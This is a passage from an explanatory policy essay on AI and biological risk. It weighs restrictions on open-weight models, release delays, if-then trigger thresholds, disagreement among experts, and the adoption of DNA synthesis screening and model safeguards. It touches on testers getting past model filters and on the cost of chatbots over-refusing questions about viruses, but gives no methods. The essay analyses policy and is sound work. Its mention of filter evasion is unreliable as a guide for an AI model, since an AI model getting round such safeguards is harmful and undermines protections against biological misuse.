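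Restricting open-weight models would be a much greater burden. Researchers use these models because they can adapt them and run them on their own computers, and a ban would take that away from everyone to stop a few people from misusing them. It would also go against the industry's direction, since EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from an American research consortium, observes that language model developers are moving increasingly towards open weights. People who put the risk at 0.005% and people who put it at 1% will rarely agree on a ban, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the burden it would impose, so they can't tell how far apart they are.

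Delaying a release is similar, because users lose the model's benefits in the meantime. Even at a low estimate of the risk, there is a good argument for accepting a short delay, because a company can still release the model later if it turns out to be safe, but can't recall weights it has already published. If a trial is due to report in two months, users lose little by waiting, and the delay might prevent an irreversible mistake. The argument gets weaker each time someone uses it, though, because another trial will always be on the way.

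### Agreeing on a trigger

The if-then thresholds discussed in Paris could help experts agree on the expensive measures. Suppose a restriction costing $5 billion would take effect only if a quarter of novices using a model completed a set of laboratory tasks. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of this can accept the restriction, because its expected cost is only $100 million. A worried expert who thinks the result is likely gets a commitment that the sceptic would never have made after seeing that result. The trigger works best if it is one of the sceptic's red flags, because the sceptic will then be more worried by the time the restriction applies.

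The two sides still have to agree on the trigger, which brings back many of their old disagreements. For example, if governments had agreed in early 2025 to impose restrictions once a model matched the best team of virologists on the VCT, the rule would have taken effect within months, years before most of FRI's participants expected a model to do that well. Opponents would probably have disputed the test. A laboratory result would be harder to dismiss but would take much longer to get.

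### Reasons to distrust the agreement

The organisers of these meetings invited people who already worked on AI and biological risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI, co-organised and funded the Washington meeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to run the Paris workshop, works to reduce such threats. Developers of open-weight models and biologists who mainly fear more paperwork would probably have found less to agree on. This doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but agreement among people who chose to attend is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

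The agreement may also be looser than it sounds. The Federation of American Scientists attributes most points to "participants" or "several attendees" and gives no vote count. It also says that no participant necessarily endorsed its policy options, which include stronger DNA screening and graded access to models' biological abilities. People who support "safeguards" may have different measures in mind, such as chatbot refusals or a licensing system.

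FRI's safeguard forecasts are also untested. FRI's panels did badly at forecasting a VCT score and a laboratory trial, and it is harder to forecast how well a law would work against a hypothetical attacker. Large epidemics are too rare to show whether the safeguard forecasts were right. But researchers can test parts of the forecast, such as how often trained testers get past a model's filters or how often suppliers question a suspicious order. It would have helped if FRI's participants had forecast those results too.

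Critics also argue that restrictions burden useful research. Most people who order synthetic DNA want it for vaccines, diagnostics or industry, and legitimate work often requires sequences from dangerous pathogens. Suppose one in a million customers who order such sequences intends harm, and a check wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. The check would then reject about 10,000 honest customers for each dangerous one it has a chance to stop. This would be tolerable if rejection meant a phone call and a short delay, but a serious loss if it ended a vaccine project. The same calculation applies to a chatbot that refuses questions about viruses.

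Peppin and colleagues also warn that rules requiring companies to assess their models for biological risk will impose a burden and give no real protection if the assessments aren't valid. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, share the worry about danger but argue that the usual remedy, filtering what a tool will answer, suits specialised biological AI tools badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They would instead check users in three tiers, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still names safeguards on models and oversight of DNA synthesis as the two critical choke points.

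### Adoption so far

Screening has attracted unusually broad support. For decades it was mostly voluntary, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* noted in 2024 that no country required it by law. That year the Biden administration required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers who screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and to extend screening to research without federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, such research makes up about a quarter of American work on human pathogens.

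The Foundation for American Innovation's 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, makes a case that people on both sides of the uplift dispute could accept. It mentions AI systems that outperform virologists, but also points out that scientists recognised the danger of mail-order DNA more than two decades ago. In August 2026, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reported that experts were still hotly debating how large the risk was.

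Despite this support, screening is still not universal. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, is still calling for universal screening that includes private-sector orders. Cost remains a major barrier to adoption, even though a check costs about a pound. This is probably because the supplier pays for the check while everyone benefits, and a competitor that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. A legal requirement would remove most of that competitor's advantage within a country, but not between countries.

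There is also some evidence that screening doesn't always work. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* reports that the think tank received a fragment of a dangerous virus's genome without having to answer any questions. This single order shows that such failures happen, but not how common they are. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* that screening is still essential but no longer enough alone, partly because countries apply it unevenly and partly because AI-designed sequences may be harder to assess.

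Safeguards on models depend more on the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, says leading developers have committed to building, testing and sharing protections against biological misuse. These commitments are mostly voluntary, and a company that keeps them may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Belfer Center wants licensed private auditors to enforce the protections, using safety goals the government sets. A sceptic about uplift could support screening without accepting any of this, because the auditors would be guarding against a danger the sceptic doubts exists.
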